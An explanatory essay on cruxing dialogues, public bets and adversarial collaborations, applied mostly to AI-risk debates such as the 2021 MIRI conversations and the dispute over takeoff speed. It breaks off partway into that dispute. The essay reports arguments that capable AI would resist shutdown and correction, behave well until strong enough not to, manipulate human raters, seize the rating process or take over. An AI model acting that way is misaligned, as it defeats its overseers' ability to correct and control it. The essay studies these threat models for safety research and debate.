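# Cruxing dialogues, public bets and adversarial collaborations on AI risk

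## What cruxes, public bets and adversarial collaborations are meant to do

Cruxing dialogues, public bets and adversarial collaborations are ways for people who disagree to find out what their disagreement depends on and, where possible, settle it. In a cruxing dialogue, each side looks for the claims its view depends on. In a public bet, two people stake money or reputation on an outcome, under terms they agree on beforehand. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design and carry out a joint test of their dispute. Over the past decade, people have used all three methods to examine how likely advanced AI is to cause an *existential catastrophe* (human extinction or some equally permanent disaster), and how soon.

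Estimates of AI risk differ enormously. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) listed estimates from people already worried about it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was at 2 per cent, the philosopher Will MacAskill at 3, the forecaster Eli Lifland at 35, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the subject, apparently above 90. Many well-informed people outside this group put the risk far below 1 per cent. The spread is puzzling because they can all read the same arguments and look at the same AI systems. Somebody's reasoning has gone badly wrong, and it would be useful to know who has made a mistake and where.

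### The people who disagree

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers hold the most pessimistic view. They work on *alignment*, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, and they expect it to fail by default. MIRI's *The Problem*, published in 2025, lays out their argument. AI progress will not stop at human ability, because developers can speed up and enlarge computer systems in ways that biology does not allow for brains. A system that can finish long, difficult projects has to pursue its objectives stubbornly, and it will treat correction or shutdown as obstacles. Developers can train a system to behave well without being able to choose, or even check, the goals behind the behaviour. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but left them with other desires, such as a taste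 for junk food. If the first attempt to align a superintelligence, an AI far beyond humans at everything, fails, there may be nobody left to try again. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless there is an aggressive policy response in the near term.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and earlier led alignment work at OpenAI, takes the same danger seriously but expects change to be more gradual and the problem more tractable. He replied to Yudkowsky in June 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which lists nineteen agreements and a larger number of disagreements. He accepts that humanity must get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks researchers can learn from experiments and failures before then. He expects AI systems to get better at improving AI gradually, through ordinary research, so that systems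 able to speed up alignment work arrive before systems able to overpower everyone. He also thinks evolution is a weak analogy because developers can shape training deliberately. He finds animal breeding a closer analogy, and thinks people bred for friendliness would quite likely turn out friendly, at least within the present range of human behaviour.

The sceptics of catastrophic risk include many academics and many *superforecasters*, generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-run questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project in which a sceptical group, made up mostly of superforecasters, explained its views. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would have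 persuaded them more. Their opponents, "the concerned", started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

These camps overlap a good deal. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that this could look like an abrupt coup. Sceptics also see a substantial risk in the long run. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a wider set of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median answer was 30 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the concerned group.

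Individuals have also changed their views, sometimes greatly. According to MIRI, Yudkowsky and two co-founders set up the institute in 2000 to *speed up* the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years he had concluded that aligning such a system would be a separate problem, and MIRI now wants development to stop until somebody solves it. The Astral Codex Ten list puts Christiano's estimate of the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reported that in November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that an AI takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Extinction and takeover are different outcomes, and the second estimate assumes full-speed development, so the gap between the figures doesn't show how far his view moved. But he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that a hypothetical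 risk at some point in the future had become a pretty severe one over the next six to twelve months. In Toronto he attributed his alarm to the field's course over the previous three to six months.

### Finding the crux

The terms *crux* and *double crux* come from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning techniques at workshops. A claim is a *crux* for someone if changing their mind about it would also change their mind about the larger question. A *double crux* is a claim that the two sides of a disagreement hold opposite views on and that is a crux for both. Duncan Sabien, who taught at CFAR, explained the idea to the public in the essay *Double crux* (2017).

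In an ordinary argument, people have a motive to hide which of their claims really matter, because an opponent would attack those. So they list the real reason among many others, and the opponent wastes time on the wrong ones. Yet each person knows the structure of their own beliefs far better than the opponent does. If both want the truth more than the win, they can save a lot of effort by telling each other which claims to challenge.

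CFAR's example is a disagreement between two teachers over whether middle-school pupils should wear uniforms. The teachers begin by making the dispute specific, because "uniforms make pupils feel better about themselves" is too vague to check and people can mean very different things by the same words. In *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, Sabien retells the story of a team of CIA analysts who all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report, but meant anything from 20 to 80 per cent by it.

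Next, each teacher separately writes down what would change their mind, and they compare lists. The first has written that uniforms soften class divisions, because rich and poor pupils can no longer judge one another by their clothes. The second thinks this is wishful thinking, but admits that it would be reason enough for uniforms if it were true. Each then checks whether the claim would change their mind by imagining that the evidence is already in. If a good study found no effect on how pupils treat one another, would the first teacher give up on uniforms, or would she still want them for another reason, such as tidiness? If she would give them up, and he would accept them on the opposite result, they have found a double crux. They still disagree about uniforms, but they agree about what the answer depends on, and somebody could study it. If the claim is too broad to study, they look for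 a narrower one that it depends on.

Beliefs come in degrees, and so do cruxes. Write A for "schools should have uniforms" and B for "uniforms soften class divisions". A person's *credence* in A, the probability they assign to it, is then

P(A) = P(A|B) × P(B) + P(A|not B) × P(not B),

where P(A|B) is their credence in A on the supposition that B is true. Say that both teachers put A at 90 per cent if B is true and at 10 per cent if it is false, and that the first gives B a 90 per cent chance while the second gives it 10. They start at 82 and 18 per cent on A, and a decisive study of B would bring them to the same number. Now suppose instead that the second teacher would go only to 30 per cent on A even if B were true. He starts at 12 per cent, and a study that confirms B leaves the pair at 90 and 30. B was a crux for her and hardly one for him, and settling it in her favour has closed 10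 points of a 70-point gap.

A natural candidate for a crux in the dispute over AI risk is whether experiments on weaker systems can teach researchers enough to align the first dangerous one. Yudkowsky and Christiano lean toward opposite answers, and much of each man's outlook seems to depend on the question. It is also hard to test.

The technique has limits that its own teachers admit. Some people have no single crux. CFAR gives the example of someone with eight reasons, any five of which would be enough. The handbook chapter also says that the method "has yet to receive formal study". A reader commented on that chapter that the practitioners he had watched reminded him of people who know no medicine debating whether a surgeon is cutting correctly. He thought they searched their own heads for a testable claim when they should have opened a textbook. This problem is worse for AI risk, because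 there is no textbook to open.

### What a bet adds

A *public bet* is a wager between named people on terms they have published. It requires a more precise prediction than an essay, which can warn that something may well happen fairly soon. The bettors must set a date and odds, which amount to a stated probability, and agree on *resolution criteria*, the written rules that decide who has won.

Someone who risks $300 to win $100 on an event can expect a profit only if the event has more than a 300/(300 + 100) = 75 per cent chance of happening, and whoever takes the other side should think the chance is lower. So if both are betting on their honest beliefs, their credences lie on opposite sides of 75 per cent, though the bet doesn't show how far from it either one is.

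In 2012 the forecaster Nate Silver, whose model favoured Barack Obama's re-election at between 3 and 4 to 1, offered a critic a bet, and the public editor of the *New York Times* objected that this was inappropriate for a *Times* journalist. The economist Alex Tabarrok defended Silver in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (Marginal Revolution, 2012). Tabarrok argued that a forecaster who believes his own odds should be willing to take either side of a modest bet at those odds, so a coin toss could decide which candidate Silver backed. Betting costs a bluffer more than it costs an honest forecaster, so a willingness to bet is evidence that a forecaster believes his stated odds.

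Resolution criteria are usually the hard part of a bet. Bryan Caplan, an economist with a long record of public wagers, bet on whether a major country would leave the European Union by 2020. A reader pointed out on Caplan's blog, Bet On It, that the underlying dispute was whether the Union would collapse, and that a first departure merely "seemed like a reasonable proxy". Britain left on 31 January 2020, and the Union did not collapse. The outcome of the bet therefore depended on a matter of weeks, which had very little to do with the bettors' disagreement.

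A single bet proves little, even if it is well written. Caplan grants this in *What a Bet Shows*, on the blog Bet On It, because the winner may have been lucky or the loser may have offered foolish odds. He thinks a track record shows more, and his own stood at 14 wins out of 14. How impressive that is depends on how safe the bets were, and a reader of the blog wondered whether he was choosing easy ones. Somebody who bets only on events with a 95 per cent chance will win fourteen in a row about half the time. If the chance is 80 per cent, that falls to about one time in 23. Careful scorekeepers therefore weight each result by the probability that each side had given it.

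Tyler Cowen, an economist who lost a bet on unemployment to Caplan, dislikes betting on disagreements because he thinks it puts the winner in a celebratory mood and lowers the quality of the conversation. He also fears that a duty to bet would become a "tax upon ideas". Caplan replied on Econlib that the tax falls on people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism. That seems a fair answer about the tax, but it doesn't address Cowen's point about mood, which may matter to people who have to keep working together after a bet.

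### Adversarial collaboration

An *adversarial collaboration* is a project in which people with opposed views jointly design and carry out a test or inquiry into their disagreement. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed it as a replacement for the usual critique, reply and rejoinder, which he called "angry science". In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a late lecture, he said that critics in that style tend to caricature the other side, refute the weakest argument in the caricature and declare total victory.

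Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman set out the usual rules for adversarial collaboration in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001), after going through the process themselves. Opponents who disagree deeply ask a colleague they both trust to act as arbiter, and they agree on a first study. Each side tries to say in advance which results would change its mind and how it would interpret results that go against it, and the arbiter records the answers. Everyone accepts beforehand that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may then propose one more. The arbiter controls the data and may publish with only one party if the other refuses to cooperate. The participants sign a single article, with separate discussions of limited length if they still disagree, and they keep to deadlines because delays cause conflict.

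The written predictions are meant to make it harder to explain away a result afterwards. Decades earlier, Kahneman had run a series of critical experiments against his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. He noticed that whoever's prediction failed would find, often within minutes, an ingenious explanation of why the result fitted their theory after all. He called this the "15 IQ point benefit" and admitted to enjoying it himself when his own predictions failed.

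Kahneman's collaboration with Ralph Hertwig, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, shows how the rules work in practice. In the experiments, people read a description of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate. Some then estimate how many women like her are "bank tellers and feminists", while others estimate how many are bank tellers. The first group tends to give the higher number, which cannot be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig predicted that a less ambiguous wording than "and" would remove the error, and Kahneman predicted that it would not. The new wording did remove it, except when participants also had to judge an unrelated category, so each man was partly right. None of the three had foreseen this. They published the results together, but Kahneman and Hertwig still disagreed about the explanation.

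Researchers cannot run this kind of experiment on a catastrophe that might happen by 2100, so the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project on AI risk used forecasting questions instead. Participants looked for questions, most of which would be settled by 2030, and estimated how much each answer would change their view of the longer-term danger.

### Three measures of success

People define success differently. For Sabien, two people have succeeded at double crux once they accept the same if-then statements, whatever they believe about the conclusion. Mellers and colleagues look for surprising results, insightful discussion and new hypotheses to test, and they say explicitly that agreement is unnecessary. Someone who wants an answer about AI will look for *convergence*, which means the two sides' credences on the original question move closer together.

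Any attempt to settle the dispute over AI risk can be judged by three tests: mutual understanding, a located crux and convergence. Mutual understanding means that each side can state the other's case in terms the other would accept. Locating a crux is harder, because both sides must name the same claim and say how much settling it would change their views. Convergence is the hardest, and it doesn't follow from the other two. The sceptics and the concerned in the 2023 project summarised each other's arguments well but barely converged. Two people can also agree on an excellent crux that nobody can check until the dangerous system exists.

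People can also converge for bad reasons, such as wanting to be polite or seeing somebody they admire change sides. Kahneman thought that in politics and religion we mostly believe what the people we love and trust believe. Two sides that have met in the middle may both be wrong. Bets have the advantage that their outcome doesn't depend on how well the bettors get along, though the loser can pay without changing his mind.

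## The 2021 conversations on how hard alignment is

In September 2021, MIRI opened chat channels in which Yudkowsky argued with researchers who thought alignment less hopeless than he did. Richard Ngo, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind, went first. Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, came next and argued mostly about how fast AI would improve. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, joined in November. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, moderated Ngo's sessions and contributed arguments. Other commenters included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work.

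Ngo's first two sessions each had two long stretches of typing with a break between them. Soares kept time, proposed cruxes and asked for paraphrases. Afterwards Ngo wrote summaries, and Yudkowsky corrected them phrase by phrase. MIRI calls the transcripts "deliberately highly unedited and raw". Rob Bensinger posted them in *2021 MIRI Conversations* with typos fixed, some messages reordered and a few names removed. The last log came out in March 2022, followed by an open discussion on the forum LessWrong, where readers could question the participants.

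The log of the first sessions between Ngo and Yudkowsky opens with Yudkowsky asking readers not to describe anything in it as his main argument, because he chooses what to say according to where the other person is stuck. This makes cruxes harder to find, since a double crux has to matter to both sides. Soares noted that the idea they spent longest on was not particularly central for Yudkowsky, who regarded it as an obvious background fact. Shah later asked Yudkowsky by email how much his overall view would change if somebody refuted that idea, but the published log contains no answer.

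### Can an AI do hard research without dangerous goals?

Ngo began by saying there was reason for optimism because humans may never have to align arbitrarily powerful AI by themselves. At some point, he said, AI systems will do most of that work.

Yudkowsky doubted there would be time. He expected that once somebody had built *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, many others would have it within three months to two years, and one of them would destroy the world by making it too powerful. The leading developers would have to use their AGI for a *pivotal act*, something drastic enough to prevent this. His usual example was building self-replicating nanomachines that melt all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He said he had no plan to do this and used the example only to show how much power a pivotal act would take.

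Ngo proposed a gentler pivotal act, in which an AI would make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky thought this was more dangerous than designing nanomachines, because the AI would need to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. Ngo said this looked like a crux for him.

Ngo argued from the different origins of humans and AI systems. Evolution shaped humans to survive in a harsh environment, and the genome is too small to pass on much knowledge, so every child has to learn about the world from scratch. Both pressures favour creatures that pursue goals flexibly. A neural network that learns from text or mathematics problems faces neither pressure. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could do a fair amount of reasoning but became incoherent in long outputs. Ngo concluded that AI might outdo the best human scientists well before it became good at seizing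 power, and that people could ask it for help with alignment in the meantime.

Yudkowsky granted much of this. He thought an AI could plausibly become superhuman at proving theorems without becoming an agent, and if a machine-checkable proof would save the world, he would have told everyone to work on that. But he knew of no pivotal act that required only a proof. Science requires hypotheses about the real world, and designing an experiment means searching for actions that have the right consequences. He calls this kind of search *consequentialism*, which is distinct from the moral theory of that name. He compared Ngo's hope to building a system that drives red cars superbly but cannot drive blue ones. Someone with enough mastery could build it, but ordinary training on red cars would produce a system that can drive blue cars too, because the skills are almost the same.

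On 8 September Ngo raised the idea of an AI that only describes how to reach a goal in a hypothetical situation, leaving humans to decide what to do with the description. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be somewhat safer if anybody could build it, but he thought people would greatly overrate the gain, since an operator could make the system dangerous again just by entering the real world as the hypothetical. Ngo then asked whether training could produce an AI that spends 99 per cent of its thought on the problem and 1 per cent on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that if an AI can design nanomachines, even 1 per cent of its time spent on how to kill its operators is lethal.

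Soares thought Ngo was looking for consequentialism inside the system's mind, while Yudkowsky saw it as a property of any plan that works. He wrote several pages of notes to help them understand each other. One example was a plan to trade five oranges for two apples and then two apples for four oranges. Whoever follows it loses an orange for nothing, because one part of the plan works against another. A plan that can force history into a narrow outcome, despite obstacles nobody foresaw, can't have many losses like that. Its steps have to reinforce one another, as photons do in a laser.

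Such a plan also needs ways to stay on target, like refocusing the beam in fog. Humans who try to switch the AI off or give it a new aim are scattering or redirecting the beam, and an effective plan would correct for that too. Developers therefore want a plan that overcomes every obstacle except the ones they create, which is an odd requirement. Alignment researchers call the willingness to accept shutdown and correction *corrigibility*. The mathematics behind the analogy implies that an effective plan has a target, but not what that target is. Yudkowsky emphatically approved of the analogy.

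The analogy is persuasive about plans that succeed in almost any circumstances, but it doesn't establish that anyone needs such a plan, and Soares suspected that Ngo doubted the need for one. He proposed as a crux whether AI that combines enormous numbers of shallow patterns, as GPT-3 did, can do enough to end the danger without deep, coherent planning. In Ngo and Yudkowsky's next session, on 14 September, he added a version about time, asking whether there will be a long period of useful, unthreatening AI in which researchers can learn to align the threatening kind. Yudkowsky expected less than five years between roughly human-level AGI and AGI that could destroy the world if somebody turned it up. Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, an outside reader's notes, lists the same two cruxes, with Yudkowsky leaning toward no on each and Ngo toward yes.

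These are good double cruxes, and the next few years of AI development could have supplied evidence on both. But the participants never agreed on what "shallow" meant. Yudkowsky suggested testing for it by giving the system a problem slightly unlike its training data and seeing whether it failed. He would have liked to say that the next GPT might learn to multiply 27 by 18 but not to find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18. He admitted at once that Codex, OpenAI's programming model, had already shown those two skills to be very close together. Without an agreed definition, each side could call the next surprising system shallow or not, depending on which supported its own view.

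Ngo had spent most of these sessions asking questions, so on 25 September he wrote up his own position. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* starts from the observation that AI had met several grand challenges, such as chess, with far less generality than people had thought necessary. He expected the same of many kinds of scientific research. He thought that training AI on bounded tasks was fairly safe, and that training it to pursue open-ended goals in the world was dangerous but also much slower, because real-world feedback takes so long to arrive. As Issawiki reconstructs the argument, narrower systems would meanwhile misbehave in ways that alarm governments, and the United States and China could then hold everyone else back. Ngo thought this would take about as much competence as banning chemical and biological weapons.

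### Whether to trust an abstraction

On 14 September Ngo questioned Yudkowsky's reasoning. In 2008 Yudkowsky had debated the economist Robin Hanson about *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI improves its own design, gets better at improving it, and so quickly surpasses everyone else. AI then made enormous progress without this, mainly because developers used more computing power. Ngo thought Yudkowsky had relied too heavily on one powerful abstraction in that debate and was now doing the same with consequentialism.

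Yudkowsky accepted that he had missed something but disputed what it was. He thought he had made a correct argument about the wrong subject. His argument was about how AI would get far beyond human ability, and he still expected self-improvement to be the way. But he thought Hanson's case for slow progress had failed at an earlier point, for a more mundane reason. Similarly, a start-up that cannot hire programmers fails before it learns whether its app can handle a million users, and its plan for serving them may have been sound.

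Ngo answered that getting from an abstraction to a forecast also requires assuming that nothing else will make the abstraction irrelevant. An argument that includes this assumption is incorrect if it turns out to be about the wrong subject, even if what it says about that subject is correct. Yudkowsky said "Sure", and added that people should learn to state such assumptions out loud, but he saw no reason to expect the next surprise to undermine consequentialism in particular. When Ngo pressed him for the probability that an unforeseen development would save humanity, he said only that it was less than 10 per cent, partly because people seemed so unprepared to take advantage of one.

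Ngo and Yudkowsky continued in public comments, which *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022) reproduces at the start of its log. Ngo had asked for impressive predictions that the theory of consequentialism had made in advance, and Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong standard. He argued that we should expect a prediction like the existence of Neptune from Newton's theory of gravity, but not from probability theory, which is a tool for organising what we know. We should instead ask whether a given situation resembles the abstraction closely enough for the tool to apply.

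Ngo answered that Yudkowsky had a concept he couldn't fully transfer, and that from outside it was hard to tell whether it was precise or just an evocative metaphor. He said George Soros's theory of reflexivity might look much the same to him. He was asking because a successful prediction, like a bet, would help him tell a precise concept from a metaphor, not out of general reverence for the scientific method. Yudkowsky seems right about probability theory, but that didn't help Ngo, who was unsure whether "consequentialism" was the same kind of tool.

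The two men had already run into this difficulty on 8 September. Yudkowsky believed that people come to understand consequentialism by working through many examples, as a child learns from apples and banknotes that things add up in any order, but he didn't know which exercises to set. Ngo offered to stop objecting and just learn, and Soares suggested continuing with the specific arguments and flagging the difficulty whenever it arose. On 14 September the talk stalled on the same problem. When Ngo asked about utility functions, which score outcomes by how much an agent wants them, Yudkowsky again said that the idea would take exercises he didn't know how to prescribe. Issawiki records only one firm prediction from that day's session, and it is of little use as a test. Asked for the least impressive technology that his model ruled out before the end of the world, Yudkowsky named copying and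 pasting a strawberry. Issawiki's author found the session frustrating, complained that Ngo seldom gave his own opinion, and wished that Soares had intervened more.

### Why capabilities might generalise further than alignment

On 6 November, Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, sent Ngo and Yudkowsky a draft summary of their debate, along with his own opinion. He published the finished summary in January (Shah, 2022). In the draft, he agreed wholeheartedly that consequentialist reasoning is a major source of danger, that high-impact plans require it, and that people will build AI that does it. He therefore agreed with Yudkowsky on most of what Ngo disputed, but was still much more optimistic than Yudkowsky.

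He gave three reasons. Partial safeguards, such as an AI that states plans without executing them, only have to work until AI is capable enough to end the danger. A powerful planner is dangerous only if its goal is bad, and he thought there was a reasonable chance that its goal would turn out good enough without much special effort. He also expected people to coordinate to some extent and avoid the riskiest projects.

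Shah's first candidate for a crux was whether narrow AI could help with alignment research. Yudkowsky, who thinks optimists rely on vague descriptions, asked what such an AI would do. Shah suggested that it could label the parts of another neural network in words that humans understand, rewrite the network as readable code, or search for inputs that make it misbehave. Yudkowsky didn't object to these projects and had ideas for more, but he thought they would produce better evidence that an AI was planning to kill people without providing a way to make it stop. Shah concluded that this was not the crux, and that the crux was probably the difficulty of alignment. Soares was hesitant about that diagnosis, which also came close to restating the question they had started with.

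Yudkowsky then imagined a concrete disaster in which a much larger version of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, learns from every video game, huge amounts of text and many robotics tasks. One day it starts to manipulate people. The company recognises the warning sign but can only suppress the symptom, while AGI keeps getting easier for everybody else to build. Shah accepted nearly all of this once he granted that the system had a bad goal, but he questioned why it would have one. He suggested that developers might train it on harmless tasks, such as answering emails, with people rating the answers, and that its good behaviour might carry over to more powerful tasks.

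Yudkowsky expected the competence to carry over and the corrigibility to fail. He and Soares gave several reasons:

- General methods of problem-solving are simple and useful in every task, so all training strengthens them. The values people want an AI to have are complicated, and most tasks don't require them.
- In MIRI's comparison with evolution, human abilities carried over to a new environment, as far as building Moon rockets, and the original objective of reproduction didn't.
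- MIRI's researchers and workshop guests had spent years trying to describe a coherent agent that lets people switch it off and doesn't try to make them do it. They never managed it.

Shah answered that the text language models learn to predict contains a lot of implicit information about human values, and that human ratings are fairly direct evidence of what people want. An AI that already understood the relevant concepts might need only a small push to adopt the right one. He didn't claim that this would work, as he saw no particular reason for it to go right and no great reason for it to go wrong. MIRI's confidence puzzled him more than any other part of its view. He could agree that a guarantee of safety would require solving each problem Soares or Yudkowsky named, but he couldn't see why everybody would almost certainly die otherwise.

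Yudkowsky compared alignment to rocketry. Rockets tend to explode because the forces in them are large relative to the strength of their materials, and when engineers misjudge a rocket, it rarely flies better than they expected. In such a field, a forecaster who wants to be pleasantly surprised as often as unpleasantly has to be extremely pessimistic. This is good advice for anyone who already knows that alignment resembles rocketry. Shah's doubts were largely about whether it does, so he seems to have had the stronger argument about how confident to be.

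They spent part of their time on a misunderstanding about the word "corrigibility". Shah had been using it for an AI that is unsure what humans want, asks them, and acts cautiously in the meantime. Yudkowsky, who had chosen the word, meant properties that stop an AI from wanting to kill its makers after they have built it slightly wrong. An AI of Shah's kind will eventually decide that it has learned enough and stop taking corrections, which is fatal if it has learned the wrong thing. They sorted this out over two days. Soares then asked Shah to explain, in terms MIRI would accept, why MIRI thought the rest of the problem was hard. Shah answered that nobody can train directly on what humanity really wants, and that even if they could, the AI might adopt some other goal that happened to fit the training. Soares marked the answer "Passable". The exchange did fairly well at producing mutual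 understanding.

It also came close to a usable crux. Everyone agreed that humanity gets only one chance with the first superintelligence it can't control. Shah wondered whether Yudkowsky also believed that experiments on weaker, controllable systems reveal almost nothing about that situation, which would explain his confidence. Yudkowsky didn't quite believe that. He said the researchers who proposed in 1955 to make major progress on AI in a single summer learned from failing that the problem was harder than they had hoped, but they still had no idea how to build AGI in 1957. Both men thought early experiments were informative but disagreed about how useful the information would be, and nobody tried to quantify the disagreement.

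Yudkowsky had said that optimists usually grow more pessimistic as events prove them wrong, and Shah offered to bet on whether alignment researchers would. The offer fell through within minutes. Yudkowsky thought he was describing attitudes that people already had, and he feared that the optimists would be proved wrong by superintelligence killing everyone, which would leave nobody to collect on a bet.

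An experiment at Redwood Research, a safety group, looked more promising as a crux. Redwood was trying to train a language model to avoid describing violence. Yudkowsky hoped that testing the model on unfamiliar material would show what it had learned in place of "nonviolence". But he added that an AI which learned the human raters' standard exactly would still be lethal at superhuman levels. The experiment was therefore a poor crux for him, because although a bad result would have supported his view, a good one would hardly have reassured him.

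In the last session, on 13 November, Shah proposed *debate*, in which two copies of an AI argue and a human judge rewards the more convincing one. Yudkowsky doubted that debate would ever matter. He expected that language models trained on text, and then on human judgements of their text, would not learn to do original science and engineering before some other kind of AI ended the world. He had told Ngo much the same in September, and both times he acknowledged that he might be wrong. Developers have since built their most capable systems largely on language models that reason in text, so his forecast looks poor, though this doesn't settle whether those systems have safe goals.

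Shah ended by complaining that when he asked why a capable AI would have a bad goal, he was often told what a capable AI would do if it had one. He called this circular and listed four arguments that would not be, among them that an AI might behave well until it was strong enough to stop behaving well. He asked whether those were the real reasons. Yudkowsky had run out of energy by then, but he was unhappy to leave a major question open and later answered it directly with two classes of reason. One was that training produces goals that merely coincide with the intended one under training conditions. The other was that human ratings contain predictable errors, so an AI that learned exactly what produces high ratings would learn that manipulating the raters, or seizing control of the rating process, produces higher ones. The published conversation ends before Shah responds.

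### What the participants said they learned

Only Ngo put a number on how far he had moved, writing in November that "This debate updated me about 15% of the way towards Eliezer's position". He had not published a starting credence, so readers cannot convert this into percentage points of risk. He attributed most of the shift to Yudkowsky's arguments about how hard it would be for people to coordinate. The two men had spent far more time on consequentialism, where Ngo found Yudkowsky's intuitions fairly plausible but too weak to support the conclusions Yudkowsky drew from them. Ngo advised others to stop debating Yudkowsky's worldview and "try to inhabit it deeply enough to rederive his conclusions", hoping that the attempt would produce clearer cruxes.

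Shah said that his overall view had not changed, but that he had learned to distinguish an AI that finds out what people want from one that is safe when its makers have got something wrong. In December 2022 he discussed the same subject with Connor Leahy of the AI company Conjecture. *Shah (DeepMind) and Leahy (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes* (Jimenez, 2023) describes Shah as still the less pessimistic of the two. Leahy mainly worried that capabilities might rise suddenly and behaviour diverge from what developers intended, which is close to what Yudkowsky had argued a year earlier.

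Soares thought the early sessions had gone slightly better than he expected. Tallinn felt that progress was most tangible when Shah and Yudkowsky worked through the MuZero scenario, and he asked for more of that.

Yudkowsky didn't report that anyone in these exchanges had shifted his view of how hard alignment is. When Ngo asked whether Christiano's arguments had changed his view of how AI would progress, Yudkowsky couldn't remember that they had. Events had changed it, particularly DeepMind's AlphaZero and the rise of deep learning. In his last conversation with Ngo, on 4 October, he conceded that GPT-3 was some evidence for a view close to Christiano's.

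### The sequels

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, the list of arguments that people had long asked him for. It clarifies that he would gladly accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal act with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. When he calls alignment difficult, he means that developers are not on course to manage even that.

Christiano's reply later that month, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, also rejected the framing Ngo had accepted. Christiano thought the idea of a pivotal act was misguided, because aligned AI could reduce the danger in many smaller ways, such as advancing alignment research or demonstrating the risk convincingly. If he is right, searching for a single task that was both safe and enough to save the world was bound to make the problem look worse than it is. Ngo had raised a similar objection in the first session,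 when he said the framing assumed doom by default, but he set it aside to keep the conversation on one subject.

Soares restated the case about generalisation in *A central AI alignment problem*, also in 2022. He thought humans could solve a technical problem this hard, but he had lost hope that they would. Hardly anyone seemed to be working on the hard parts, and he didn't expect most people to see the need until it was too late.

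In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, published a summary of a long written exchange in which he and Soares had returned to Ngo's original question. Soares thought that training an AI to do research good enough to matter would, by default, almost certainly give it dangerous aims. Karnofsky thought this was possible but much less likely. They revised the summary together until both were reasonably happy with it, but they still disagreed about the question itself.

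Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. MIRI presented the book as an attempt to raise the alarm with the widest possible audience. The book again relies on the comparison with evolution that Christiano had criticised in 2022. Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* criticises one of the book's central arguments, as part of a series on how developers could build increasingly powerful AI safely, in particular by controlling its motivations.

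## The dispute over takeoff speed and the search for a bet

How much researchers can learn from weaker AI systems depends partly on how long they can study them before dangerous ones arrive. Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about how long that would be. They argued about *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A takeoff is *slow* if years of visible, economy-wide acceleration come first, and *fast* if they don't.

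Yudkowsky and Hanson had debated the same question in 2008, in front of thousands of blog readers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Hanson expected AI to change the world as farming and industry had, over decades, with each invention making the next ones possible. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers had human-like AI, extra computing power and the AI's own work would make it superintelligent within a few hours to a few years. Hanson also expected the first human-like AIs to be uploaded human brains, but machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading. Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, though he gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

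### Four years before one

The essay predicts that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. For the same reasons, Christiano expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

Output that grows at a steady rate g doubles in n years if (1 + g)^n = 2, so g = 2^(1/n) − 1. Doubling in eight years requires growth of about 9 per cent a year, doubling in four years about 19 per cent, doubling in two years about 41 per cent and doubling in one year 100 per cent. When the two men discussed the criterion in 2021, Christiano looked up world growth and found that it had been 3 to 4 per cent a year since 2010, with a high of about 5.5 per cent in 2006 and 2007. At 3 per cent, output takes a little over 23 years to double.

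The word "complete" matters because the four-year doubling must end before the one-year doubling begins. If output grows by 3 per cent a year until 2040 and then doubles during 2041, the four years to the end of 2041 contain a doubling, but they were not over when 2041 began, so this is a fast takeoff. If output instead rises from 100 to 112, 130, 158 and 205 in successive years, and then to 420 a year later, this is a slow takeoff, even though growth over those five years would be faster than in any earlier five-year period.

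A slow takeoff gives people warning, so they can test systems slightly below human level and get governments involved before the worst of the danger. In a fast takeoff, researchers have to prepare without that trial and error, although a single careful developer might have more control over the outcome. A slow takeoff can still be dangerous, and Christiano regarded the danger from misaligned AI as almost independent of takeoff speed.

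### Why Christiano expected a smooth curve

On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky read the essay and typed his objections into MIRI's chat as he went. Christiano answered that evening, and the two continued the discussion over the following weeks with Cotra and several others.

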